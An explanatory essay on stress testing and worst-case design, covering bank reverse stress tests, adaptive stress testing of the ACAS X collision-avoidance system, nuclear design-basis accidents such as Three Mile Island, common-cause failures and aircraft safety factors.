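Take a bank that loses money when unemployment rises (*x*) and house prices fall (*y*). Its loss in millions of dollars is

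*L* = 3*x* + 4*y*

The two factors have a correlation of 0.5, and the supervisor considers every scenario within a distance of 3. The worst of these is *x* = 2.47 and *y* = 2.71, which costs the bank $18.2 million. Neither factor reaches 3, because a large move in both is less plausible than a large move in one. House prices move further than the other factor because they cost the bank more.

A supervisor who sets both factors to 3 by hand gets a loss of $21 million, but the scenario lies at a distance of 3.46, outside the boundary. Setting unemployment to 3 and leaving house prices at their average gives a loss of only $9 million at the same distance, because unemployment seldom rises so far without house prices falling. If house prices instead fall by 1.5, the amount expected given the rise in unemployment, the distance drops to 3 and the loss rises to $15 million. Breuer and colleagues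 prove that, for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, a scenario that fixes only some of the factors is most plausible when the others take their expected values given the fixed ones.

The result depends heavily on the correlation. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the worst loss within a distance of 3 to $20.5 million. Markets that move separately in calm years often fall together in a crisis, so a correlation estimated from calm years can make a bank look safer than it is.

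Breuer and colleagues tried the search on a model bank with €1 million of loans, whose borrowers earned euros but owed Swiss francs. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000. A portfolio of riskier borrowers still earned €15,950 in a hand-picked scenario where the economy shrank by 3%, at a distance of 5.42. In the worst scenario at the same distance, that portfolio lost €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators required. The danger was a rise in the franc, which increased what borrowers owed in euros and caused many to default.

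The search also found that the worst scenario could change sharply when the boundary widened. With safer borrowers and a boundary at 4, the worst scenario was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's interest margin and left a profit of €13,859. With the boundary at 6, it was a much stronger franc, which caused a loss of €135,203. Someone who had tested only the smaller moves would have worried about a weaker franc and missed the greater danger from a much stronger one.

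The distances themselves are less trustworthy. The search identified the right danger, but the historical data made it look far too remote. If economic growth followed a normal distribution, a fall 5.42 standard deviations below average would have a chance of about 1 in 30 million a year. The Austrian and euro-area economies both shrank by more than 3% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. By August 2011 the franc had risen past the level in the scenario that produced the €135,203 loss, although it took longer than the single year the model allowed.

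In *Severe but plausible*, Gavell, Kritzman and Kulasekaran used the Mahalanobis distance to assess the Federal Reserve's scenarios after the outbreak of Covid-19. They found the scenarios "not even remotely plausible" on conventional statistical assumptions, but more plausible when they replaced the normal distribution with one based on observed data. They also warn that implausible scenarios make banks hold capital they could otherwise lend.

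If analysts instead draw the boundary to contain a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%, it grows as they add risk factors, even irrelevant ones. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, two managers describe the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310, and the second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Fixing the distance avoids this but weakens the link with probability. With 150 factors, an ordinary outcome lies at a distance of about 12 from the average, because many small deviations add up, so a boundary at 3 excludes nearly everything that will happen. In *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (2013), Breuer and Csiszár later searched over whole probability distributions instead of single scenarios, which also covers the possibility that the original distribution was wrong.

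### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and finds the most plausible scenario that would cause it. Suppose the bank in the example fails if it loses $20 million. The nearest scenario that causes this loss is *x* = 2.70 and *y* = 2.97, at a distance of 3.29. The bank passes the ordinary test, which covers scenarios up to a distance of 3, but the reverse test shows that failure is only 0.29 beyond that limit. If the correlation were 0.9, the distance to failure would be 2.93 and the bank would fail the ordinary test.

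Structural engineers use the same calculation to find the most likely combination of heavy load and weak material at which a structure fails, which they call the design point. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, borrow the term for banks. They add a newspaper-based index of geopolitical tension to the usual economic factors. Their model converts each combination of these factors into defaults, losses and the bank's capital ratio, and finds the most likely combination that pushes the ratio below a chosen limit.

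They also address the objection that financial shocks have fatter tails than the normal distribution. Switching to Student's *t* distribution, which gives extreme events more weight, changes the probability of the most likely failure scenario but not the scenario itself. In the example, the chance of a shock at least 3.29 from normal conditions is about 1 in 220 under the normal distribution and 1 in 50 under a *t* distribution with six degrees of freedom and the same covariances. These figures are higher than the bank's chance of failure because many shocks of that size would do it no harm. Under the normal distribution, the bank would lose $20 million or more only about once in 2,000 trials.

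A test based on a single design point can miss a quite different route to failure that is almost as likely. Hurlin and colleagues therefore collect many scenarios that breach the limit and are nearly as plausible as the most likely one, then pick 5 to 12 that differ as much as possible. They have not yet applied the method to a real bank. Their formula also understates the target that the European Central Bank (ECB) set for its own reverse test, which was a fall of 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in the capital ratio. The formula cuts the ratio by 3% of its value, so a bank at 15% would fall to 14.55% instead of 12%.

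The calculation can also measure how good an existing set of scenarios is. Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021), in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, take the scenario in the set that causes a portfolio's largest loss and divide its probability density by that of the most likely scenario causing the same loss. A score near 1 means that no other scenario with the same loss is much more plausible. In the example, setting both factors to 3 scores 0.96, while raising unemployment alone scores less than 0.01. When Cohort and colleagues added four scenarios to a set of six and tested them on 264 bond portfolios, the average score rose from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, the old set had no shock in the direction that mattered, and a new scenario caused more than twice the loss of the old worst one and was about 19 times as plausible.

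In 2026 the ECB asked 110 banks to each devise a geopolitical crisis that would cause the target capital loss of 300 basis points, without assuming any new government help. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the median capital loss in past European banking crises was 225 to 250 basis points in a year, so the target was conservative without being extreme. About a quarter of the banks described a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or cyber attacks.

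Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to lose the same amount. This could mean that they were safer, or that their models barely responded to worsening conditions, and the ECB is concerned about the second possibility. The ECB also found that some banks expected to keep growing during a crisis. Many planned to recover in similar ways, which might not work if they all tried at once. Testing one bank at a time can easily miss this common-cause failure.

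### When the data run out

All these methods need a probability distribution, and data are scarcest for the extreme events that matter most. In a sample of 1,000 days, only about one will have a loss in the worst 0.1%. An analyst can't learn from one day which combinations of shocks tend to cause such losses.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) stretches ordinary observations into extreme ones. Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies rare events, shows that when a very rare event does occur, it nearly always occurs in the most likely way it could. Deo's method enlarges each observation while trying to keep the proportions that make a large loss most likely. It multiplies the largest risk factor by a number *s* and the smaller ones by less. With *s* = 2, for example, an observation of 9 and 2 becomes 18 and about 2.8. The analyst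 keeps the stretched observations that produce more than the chosen loss.

Deo tested this on simulated networks of insurers and banks, using a million simulated cases to establish the true answer. With samples of 250 to 1,000 observations, the method closely reproduced the pattern of the worst 0.1% of losses in the insurance network, including how many firms were in distress and how concentrated the losses were. The Gaussian copula, a standard alternative that links the risk factors through a normal distribution, produced no losses of that size in 100,000 attempts, even though it had the correct distribution for each separate factor.

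The method assumes that extreme losses arise in the same way as the more moderate ones in the data. The simulations were built to satisfy this assumption. The method would not have helped TEPCO, whose records of past tsunamis came from earthquakes unlike the one that caused the 2011 tsunami.

### Searching a simulator

In aviation, a scenario is a sequence of events, not a single set of numbers. Whether two aircraft collide depends on what each pilot does from second to second, how quickly they respond to warnings and what errors the sensors make. An engineer could look for collisions by running a simulator millions of times with random behaviour, but with a good warning system nearly every run would end safely.

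Adaptive stress testing searches the simulator for the most likely path to failure. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as a turn or a delayed response, and adds the logarithm of their probability to its score. If the run ends without a failure, the score is reduced by a penalty that is larger the further apart the aircraft were. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path that ends in failure gets the highest score. A collision that needs two events with a 1 in 100 chance each (1 in 10,000 together) scores higher than one that needs six events with a 1 in 10 chance each (1 in a million). The algorithm only has to control the simulator's random choices and observe the outcome, so it doesn't need information about how the warning system works internally.

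Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions and tell them whether to climb or descend. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and took the starting positions from a statistical model of encounters in American airspace. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to the system's advice, so instructions that had been sensible a few seconds earlier steered them toward each other.

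The algorithm was steering every encounter towards disaster, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe either, because the search may have missed a path that existed. The paths it did find were the useful results, since engineers could replay and examine them. Lee and colleagues also adapted the search to find encounters in which the new system fails and the older one it was meant to replace does not. Such encounters matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to allow the change.

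A system may have many less likely paths to failure that together are more dangerous than the most likely one. In 2024, Delecki and colleagues at Stanford University trained a diffusion model, the kind of AI used to generate images, to produce a range of failures. They trained it in rounds, each time on simulated runs that came closer to failure. In tests on simulated robots, it found more kinds of failure than earlier methods, with fewer runs. Researchers use related search methods to find inputs that make language models misbehave.

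### The record

Stress tests have sometimes worked well. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published tests of the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Most raised it from private investors, and confidence in the banks began to recover. The government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, so supervisors could publish bad results without leaving a bank short of capital.

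European supervisors had no such promise behind them, and their first tests did badly. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks, and seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a tougher test and told Allied Irish alone to raise €13.3 billion, nearly four times the shortfall the 2010 test had found across Europe.

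The European Banking Authority (EBA) tested 90 banks in July 2011. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, finished the adverse scenario with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Within three months its short-term lenders had pulled out, and governments had to break it up. The test had measured Dexia's capital, but the bank failed because it ran out of cash. Bankia, a Spanish bank, also passed, but the test relied on figures that overvalued its property loans. In May 2012 it asked the Spanish state for €19 billion.

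The scenarios were also too mild. Investors were worried that Greece and other governments would default, but in 2010 supervisors counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, which excluded most of the banks' holdings. A default by a euro-area government was politically awkward to include in an official scenario, but it was plausible, and Greece defaulted in March 2012.

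The EBA defended the 2011 test partly by pointing out that it had published more than 3,000 figures for each bank, so investors who distrusted the scenario could calculate the effect of a default themselves. Later that year it told large banks to value their government bonds at market prices and hold capital of 9%. On this basis they were about €115 billion short, 46 times the July figure, although much of the difference came from the higher pass mark. Since 2016 the European tests have had no pass mark, and supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital each bank should hold.

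In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured how far a statistical model of the economy has to depart from its baseline to reproduce each scenario. Their scale runs from 0.5, for no departure, to 1, for an enormous one, and they regard 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario that is severe but plausible. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81. The 2023 and 2025 scenarios were more severe, scoring about 0.93 and 0.90.

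For a model with eight variables over 12 quarters, a score of 0.9 is equivalent to a single shock of 10 standard deviations. The scenario can spread this over 96 shocks averaging about one standard deviation each, but so many are unlikely to go wrong together. Figueres and colleagues also found that because Europe had less financial risk in 2025 than in 2021 or 2023, it took larger shocks to cause a recession of a given depth. After adjusting for this, they judged the 2025 scenario the most severe. A weakness of the scale is that a higher score indicates both greater severity and lower plausibility, and the economists propose no maximum beyond which a scenario stops being plausible.

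A severe scenario doesn't help if it moves a variable in the wrong direction, for example by assuming that interest rates fall when the danger is that they rise. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose sharply and reduced the value of its bonds. By the end of 2022, it had unrecognised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. When depositors learned that it was selling other bonds at a loss, they withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed the same week, and First Republic failed in May.

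The Federal Reserve had not yet put Silicon Valley Bank through its stress test, because Congress and the regulators had relaxed the rules for banks of that size. The test might not have caught the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The Fed's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions in which short-term rates fell to zero or stayed close to it, and falling rates raise the value of bonds. The bank's own models showed that it had breached its limits on interest-rate risk. According to the Fed's review of the failure, managers responded by changing the models' assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank.

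A rough reverse test would have needed only three numbers. The bank held about $91 billion of bonds to maturity, and at the end of 2022 each percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates would have reduced their value by about 6.2%, or $5.6 billion. A rise of about 2.8 points would therefore have wiped out the bank's $16 billion of equity. Ten-year rates rose by about 2.4 points during 2022.

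In its review, the Fed accepted that it should test banks against a wider range of risks. In 2024 it added exploratory scenarios, including some in which interest rates rise and banks have to pay much more to keep their deposits. It published the results only for large banks as a group and did not use them to set any bank's capital.

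## Does surviving the worst case cover the rest?

Silicon Valley Bank could have passed a stress test based on a deep recession and still failed when interest rates rose. Surviving one severe event proves little about other events unless someone has shown that those events are less demanding. Engineers who design for the worst plausible failure rely on a bounding argument, which holds that a plant able to withstand a short list of severe events can withstand nearly everything else. The argument makes four assumptions.

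1. The list includes every important kind of failure.
2. Each event on the list, called a bounding case, is at least as demanding as the events it stands for.
3. The plant's protections fail independently of one another.
4. The events left off the list are rare enough to neglect.

Suppose engineers sort the events they can foresee into groups. Group 1 has a total frequency of *f*₁ a year, and the protections have a chance *q*₁ of failing against its bounding case. Harmful events outside every group have a frequency of *r*. The frequency of a serious accident is then at most

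*f*₁*q*₁ + *f*₂*q*₂ + … + *r*

Engineers can use one value of *q*, the probability that the protections fail when needed, for a whole group because the bounding case is the most demanding. The protections are independent, so engineers can calculate *q* by multiplying the failure probabilities of the separate devices. If ten groups of events each occur once in 1,000 years, and the protections fail once in 10,000 demands, the listed events cause an accident at most once in a million years. But if the designers have overlooked something that causes an accident once in 10,000 years, the true accident frequency is about 100 times higher, and better protection against the ten listed groups will hardly reduce it.

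### Finding every kind of failure

Edward Teller chaired the AEC's first committee on reactor safeguards from 1947 to 1949. The committee asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. If its members could then think of a worse plausible accident, they judged the planner's analysis inadequate. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) recounts this history and quotes Clifford Beck's 1959 admission that nobody could be entirely sure of having examined every potential accident. Beck thought the search was still worthwhile because it often made a reactor safer.

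No method guarantees a complete list, according to *Design Basis Accidents* (2009), a chapter from a Canadian course on reactor safety that the engineer Snell co-wrote. It recommends using more than one. A top-down search starts with the harm, which at the plant behind the wall would be material escaping from its tank. The engineers would ask what could immediately cause the escape, such as overheating or a crack, and then trace each cause back to the failure of individual parts. In a bottom-up search, they would start with the parts and ask what happens if a particular pump seizes, and then what happens if its backup fails too.

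Engineers also hold hazard and operability studies, in which specialists go through a process step by step using guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For example, they ask what would happen if too much water flowed through a pipe, or if it flowed backwards. ONR warns that it is hard to show that such meetings have covered a highly complex system, and that going through a system component by component may not suit software, because it can fail internally in complicated ways. Its inspectors expect designers to consider maintenance as well as normal running, since during maintenance workers may deliberately open barriers that normally contain the material.

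British operators summarise the results in a fault schedule, a table that links each starting fault to the protections against it. One for the flooded plant might begin like this, with illustrative figures:

| Starting fault | Frequency | Result if nothing responds | Main protection | Second, different protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River between 6 and 7 metres | 1 in 500 a year | Water enters the plant | Flood wall | Watertight doors and pumps |
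| Loss of outside power | 1 in 10 a year | Cooling stops | Diesel generators | |
| Break in a cooling pipe | 1 in 5,000 a year | Cooling stops | Standby cooling loop | Not normally expected |

The empty cell is a problem because ONR expects a second kind of protection against any serious fault more frequent than about once in 1,000 years. A fault schedule makes missing protections like this easy to spot, but it can't show a fault that nobody listed.

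Designers of water-cooled reactors can start from lists of faults regulators and engineers have built up over decades. In its 2026 guide, which covers reactors of any type, the NRC tells designers to start with a blank sheet instead. Old lists can carry over assumptions about how a plant behaves, and they encourage people to ask which listed events apply instead of which events are missing. The agency's advisers had also warned that people tend to believe new designs are perfect, and suggested that designers ask how they could make the system fail. ONR lets operators use established lists but expects them to justify the result for any novel features. Designers would get most of the benefit of both approaches by doing the blank-sheet search first and then checking it against the old lists.

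Aviation provides some evidence that omissions are more dangerous than poor checking. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and traces the failures that did occur to faults in the requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could cause flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the designers had not dealt properly with this hazard. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

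Calculating probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Nourbakhsh points out in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that probabilistic studies leave out some causes, such as how well an organisation performs, because nobody has a method for analysing them.

### A small leak at Three Mile Island

Once engineers have shown that the wall holds back a 7-metre flood, they don't need to repeat the calculation for 5 or 6 metres, because lower floods push less hard on the same wall. Analysts sometimes make a bounding case harsher than anything that could happen, for example by combining a pressure and a temperature that cannot occur together.

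Surviving the worst case covers the other events only if they all depend on the same protections. A 5-metre flood that lasts three weeks never triggers the 6-metre shutdown, and it might wear out the pumps while the plant is still running. ONR gives the example of a broken pipe in a pressurised water reactor, where high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid. A large break relieves the pressure by itself, so low-pressure pumps can refill the reactor. A small break may leave the pressure too high for those pumps until someone lowers it, using equipment that isn't needed for a large break.

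American regulators concentrated on large breaks when they licensed reactors. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply to its steam generators. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose and opened a relief valve on the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and water escaped for more than two hours.

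The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control-room light had misled the operators. The light showed that a signal had been sent to close the valve, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically and delivered 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much water the reactor had. That level was rising because steam elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser, even though the reactor was running short of water. The operators had been trained to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

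More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The hot cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen. The hydrogen burned within ten hours and raised the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch, but the building held. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling circuit.

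The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps. The equipment could therefore cope with the small leak, but the operators could not because neither their procedures nor their instruments had prepared them for it. In a large break, pressure and water level fall together, so operators would not worry that the reactor was too full.

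Several people had seen the danger. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a backup valve. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also raised the problem, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC warned other plants.

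The 1975 reactor safety study found that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. By 1979, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. Given the study's figures, the Commission thought people should have expected an accident of this kind by then.

Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, supported most of its conclusions but dissented from parts of its account in *Supplemental Views*. He stressed that analysts had studied and predicted small-break accidents before 1979. He also disagreed with the Commission about hydrogen. During licensing, the utility and the NRC had agreed that little hydrogen would collect for weeks after a large break, so the Commission treated the burn as an effect that the large-break analysis had failed to cover. Pigford replied that an analysis of any break, large or small, would predict large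 amounts of hydrogen if it assumed that operators cut the cooling as drastically as they did in the accident.

Pigford was right about the physics, but his reply shows the weakness of the licensing analysis, which assumed that the emergency cooling would keep running and so could not bound an accident in which people turned it down. Pigford himself wrote that analysts had paid too little attention to operators' ability to defeat a safety system.

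The Commission recommended studying small breaks and multiple failures, especially human failures, and installing instruments that show the actual position of valves. British analysts now commonly assume that operators in the control room do nothing useful for the first 30 minutes of an accident. This pessimistic assumption still wouldn't have covered Three Mile Island, where the operators' actions made the accident worse. Designers therefore also have to include human errors in their list of starting faults.

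### Failures with a shared cause

Nuclear designers must normally meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to keep working if any one of its components fails. Under ONR's guidance, analysts assume the initial fault, any damage it causes, the worst maintenance conditions the rules permit, and the single additional failure that does the most harm. If the flooded plant needs one working pump, it must have three, because one might be under repair when another fails to start.

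The President's Commission criticised the American version for not requiring applicants to analyse two independent failures. Pigford thought this criticism misrepresented a confusingly named rule. Applicants had to assume at least three failures: a component failure that started the accident, the loss of either all external or all internal power, and the failure of whichever active component would make the result worst.

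The criterion can be applied without estimating a failure probability, which is useful when data are scarce. But three identical pumps would satisfy it even if a single batch of bad bearings could stop them all. That would be a common-cause failure, like the dirty fuel on the ship.

Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a share β of each pump's failures has a cause that also disables the other. If *q* is the failure rate of one pump, the chance of losing both is

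β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

If one tenth of pump failures come from causes that disable both pumps (β = 0.1), the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third identical pump exposed to the same causes would reduce the chance of losing all of them by less than 1%. Halving β would roughly halve that chance, so the engineers would do better to buy a different kind of pump or put the second one in another building.

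Canadian engineers set their early safety targets by this kind of multiplication. According to *Design Basis Accidents*, Ernest Siddall in 1959 allowed one loss of coolant in 50 years and one failure of the shutdown system in 500 attempts, or one disaster in 25,000 reactor-years. Two years later G. C. Laurence proposed one failure of ordinary equipment in 10 years, and one failure in 100 demands for each of the protective systems and the containment, or one disaster in 100,000 years. Laurence's separate targets were modest enough for operators to check within a few years, but the combined figure depended on the failures being independent, which was hard to verify systematically until the mid-1980s.

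The Canadians tried to secure independence by keeping safety equipment apart from the equipment that normally ran the reactor. They had distrusted shutdown systems since 1952, when an accident damaged the core of a research reactor whose shutdown rods were sensitive to dirt. Their power reactors eventually had two fully independent shutdown systems.

ONR expects the second protection against frequent faults to work on a different principle from the first where practicable, and to avoid sharing power supplies, control systems or staff with it. Location also matters. At Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 5 and 6 stood on higher ground than the three that melted down and kept enough emergency power to cool their cores (Liu, 2025, *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*).

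Separate teams can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program, then ran them on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse designs make a system more reliable, but the gain is hard to measure. The same doubt applies to AI agents that check each other's work.

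### Past the edge of the design basis

An 8-metre wall keeps out a 7.9-metre flood, but another 20 centimetres of water could submerge every pump and generator. If a plant has a cliff edge like this just outside its design basis and the hydrologists have underestimated flood heights by half a metre, an event that everyone had agreed to neglect becomes a likely cause of disaster.

Nuclear regulators now require designers to consider events outside the operating envelope. The frequencies in this table are the Canadian and American ones Liu gives, and the first two goals follow Nourbakhsh's summary of American practice.

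| Condition | Frequency per reactor per year | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disturbance | Above 1 in 100 | No fuel damage, and the plant can restart |
| Design basis accident | 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 | Limited fuel damage, and doses outside the plant stay within limits |
| Design extension condition | Below 1 in 100,000 | Prevent severe fuel damage, or contain the melted core |

Design extension conditions are accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve additional failures. Designers use them to find practicable improvements. According to ONR's *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022), analysts can normally make realistic assumptions about such accidents instead of pessimistic ones. Realistic assumptions help when they write instructions for operators. If a pessimistic calculation made the containment seem about to burst, operators might release radioactive gas from it too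 early.

Designers must also "practically eliminate" accidents that would cause a very large release, or one too early for people nearby to protect themselves. They must show that such an accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. ONR doesn't accept a probability as the only evidence. For example, the sudden rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel could destroy every barrier at once, and some analyses put its frequency as low as 1 in 100 million a year. *Design Basis Accidents* treats that figure with scepticism because no operating record could establish it, so designers also rely on high-quality manufacture and regular inspection.

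Nourbakhsh explains that before 2011, American regulators mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely and paid less attention to coping with them. They assumed that defence in depth had made such accidents so improbable that little more was needed. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis.

European leaders ordered stress tests of nuclear plants in March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami at Fukushima. Operators calculated how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before it damaged the fuel. They then assumed that the plant had lost its outside power, backup generators and normal supply of cooling water, however unlikely that was, and calculated how long they would have to prevent a meltdown. National regulators checked the results, and international teams reviewed the regulators' reports in early 2012.

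The tests had no pass mark. The reviewers found no technical reason to close any plant, but nearly all the plants needed improvements. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that at four reactors, in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. It estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion for all 132 reactors in the European Union. The tests were calculations, done largely by the companies that ran the plants, and a separate group dealt with deliberate attacks. But the tests assumed that the failures had happened, which avoided arguments about whether they were credible.

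Britain's chief nuclear inspector concluded that the country's approach to setting its design basis was sound, but recommended that the industry analyse severe accidents over longer periods, up to the point where the plant was stable again, and consider what central stocks of equipment it would need.

In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for an external event that cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. Under the industry's response, called FLEX, a plant first uses installed equipment such as batteries, then portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally equipment from elsewhere. Plants keep at least one more set of the main portable equipment than their reactors need. Depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more within 24 hours.

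Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience within the design basis from resilience beyond it. Engineers usually know how to achieve the first, with spare components and fault-tolerant systems. The second means handling events that people had dismissed as incredible and complete surprises. A portable pump helps with both because it can cool a reactor whatever disabled the installed pumps. But they warn that the variety and spare resources that help with surprises can make a system more expensive and less suited to the events its designers expected.

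FLEX may have a cliff edge of its own. When the NRC made the requirements permanent in 2019, it voted three to two to drop a draft provision that would have made plants protect the equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes. At a plant whose old estimate was too low, one flood could disable both the installed pumps and the portable ones.

### Arguments over planning for the worst

This preparation costs money that could reduce other risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), argues that people tend either to ignore unlikely disasters or to overreact to them. A vivid outcome can make them overlook its probability. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances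 of losing $20, the median answers were $1 and $18.

Sunstein also points out that precautions create risks of their own. A country that closes its reactors for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal, which pollutes the air every day. He still accepts that guarding against the worst outcome can make sense when that outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can estimate its probability, and the precaution doesn't cost too much.

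The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher in the essay *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010). He wrote that people who focus on the worst case consider only half of the cost-benefit calculation, and can use such thinking to support either side of an argument. For example, opponents of a new reactor can say that it might melt down, while supporters can say that society might run out of power and collapse without it.

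This criticism applies more to unlimited worst-case thinking than to a design basis, which deliberately excludes the most extreme events. Nourbakhsh explains that the NRC weighs costs against benefits for any improvement beyond "adequate protection" of the public, but disregards cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC ordered FLEX as a matter of adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost.

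Focusing on the worst case can also draw attention away from more common harms. Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators had studied the large break closely but gave too little attention to the more likely small leak. Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar danger in the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which concentrate on catastrophes caused by malicious users. They want commitments to cover representative risks as well, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a system repeats it on a vast scale. If people ask a billion questions a day and one answer in a million does serious harm, 1,000 people could be seriously harmed every day.

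In *Worst Cases* (2005), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that disasters are a normal part of life, and that officials too often stop thinking about a disaster because it is unlikely. Clarke recommends "possibilistic" thinking, which asks what would happen if an event occurred, alongside the usual question of how likely it is. When TEPCO's managers asked for more study of the 15.7-metre tsunami, they could also have asked what such a wave would do to the generators. Moving a few generators uphill would have cost far less than building a new sea wall.

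Clarke defends only some disaster plans. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke called official plans for surviving a nuclear war and cleaning up huge oil spills "fantasy documents" because they reassured the public with promises that nobody had the means to keep.

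## The operating envelope: how its limits are set and how they erode

An operating limit can also formally remain in place after people stop following it. Analyses of a system's worst plausible failures usually assume that the system was within its operating envelope when the failure began.

Each condition in the envelope has a normal range, a permitted limit and a point of failure. At the plant behind the flood wall, these are river levels of 2, 6 and 8 metres. The 4 metres between the normal level and the limit give operators room to work and time to react, and the 2 metres between the limit and failure allow for the river to keep rising after the shutdown.

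### One and a half times the greatest expected load

Aircraft designers have a standard margin for strength. They work out the limit load, the greatest load they expect the structure to meet in service. Under the US rules for airliners in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), they then multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking. If the limit load comes from a 2.5 g manoeuvre, when the wings support 2.5 times the aircraft's weight, the wings must survive 3.75 g. The current rules for small aeroplanes in the eCFR, the government's online edition, use the same factor.

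*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the factor of 1.5 to the US Army Air Corps, which adopted it in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in 1934. The figure came from engineers noticing that aircraft with roughly this much spare strength were flying safely, not from a calculation of risk. A larger factor would have covered more unexpected loads but added weight. Various spacecraft have used 1.4.

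The factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the extra bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the stress analysis assumed but still within manufacturing tolerance. It doesn't cover mistakes in the analysis, weak material or badly drilled holes, although Zipay and colleagues, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, often met engineers who thought it did. Those errors use up margin that the part needs for the things the factor does cover. If a part is 10% weaker than its specification, the factor falls from 1.5 to 1.35. If the load is also 15% higher than the analysts calculated, the factor falls to about 1.17, and a gust that the aircraft should have survived could break it.

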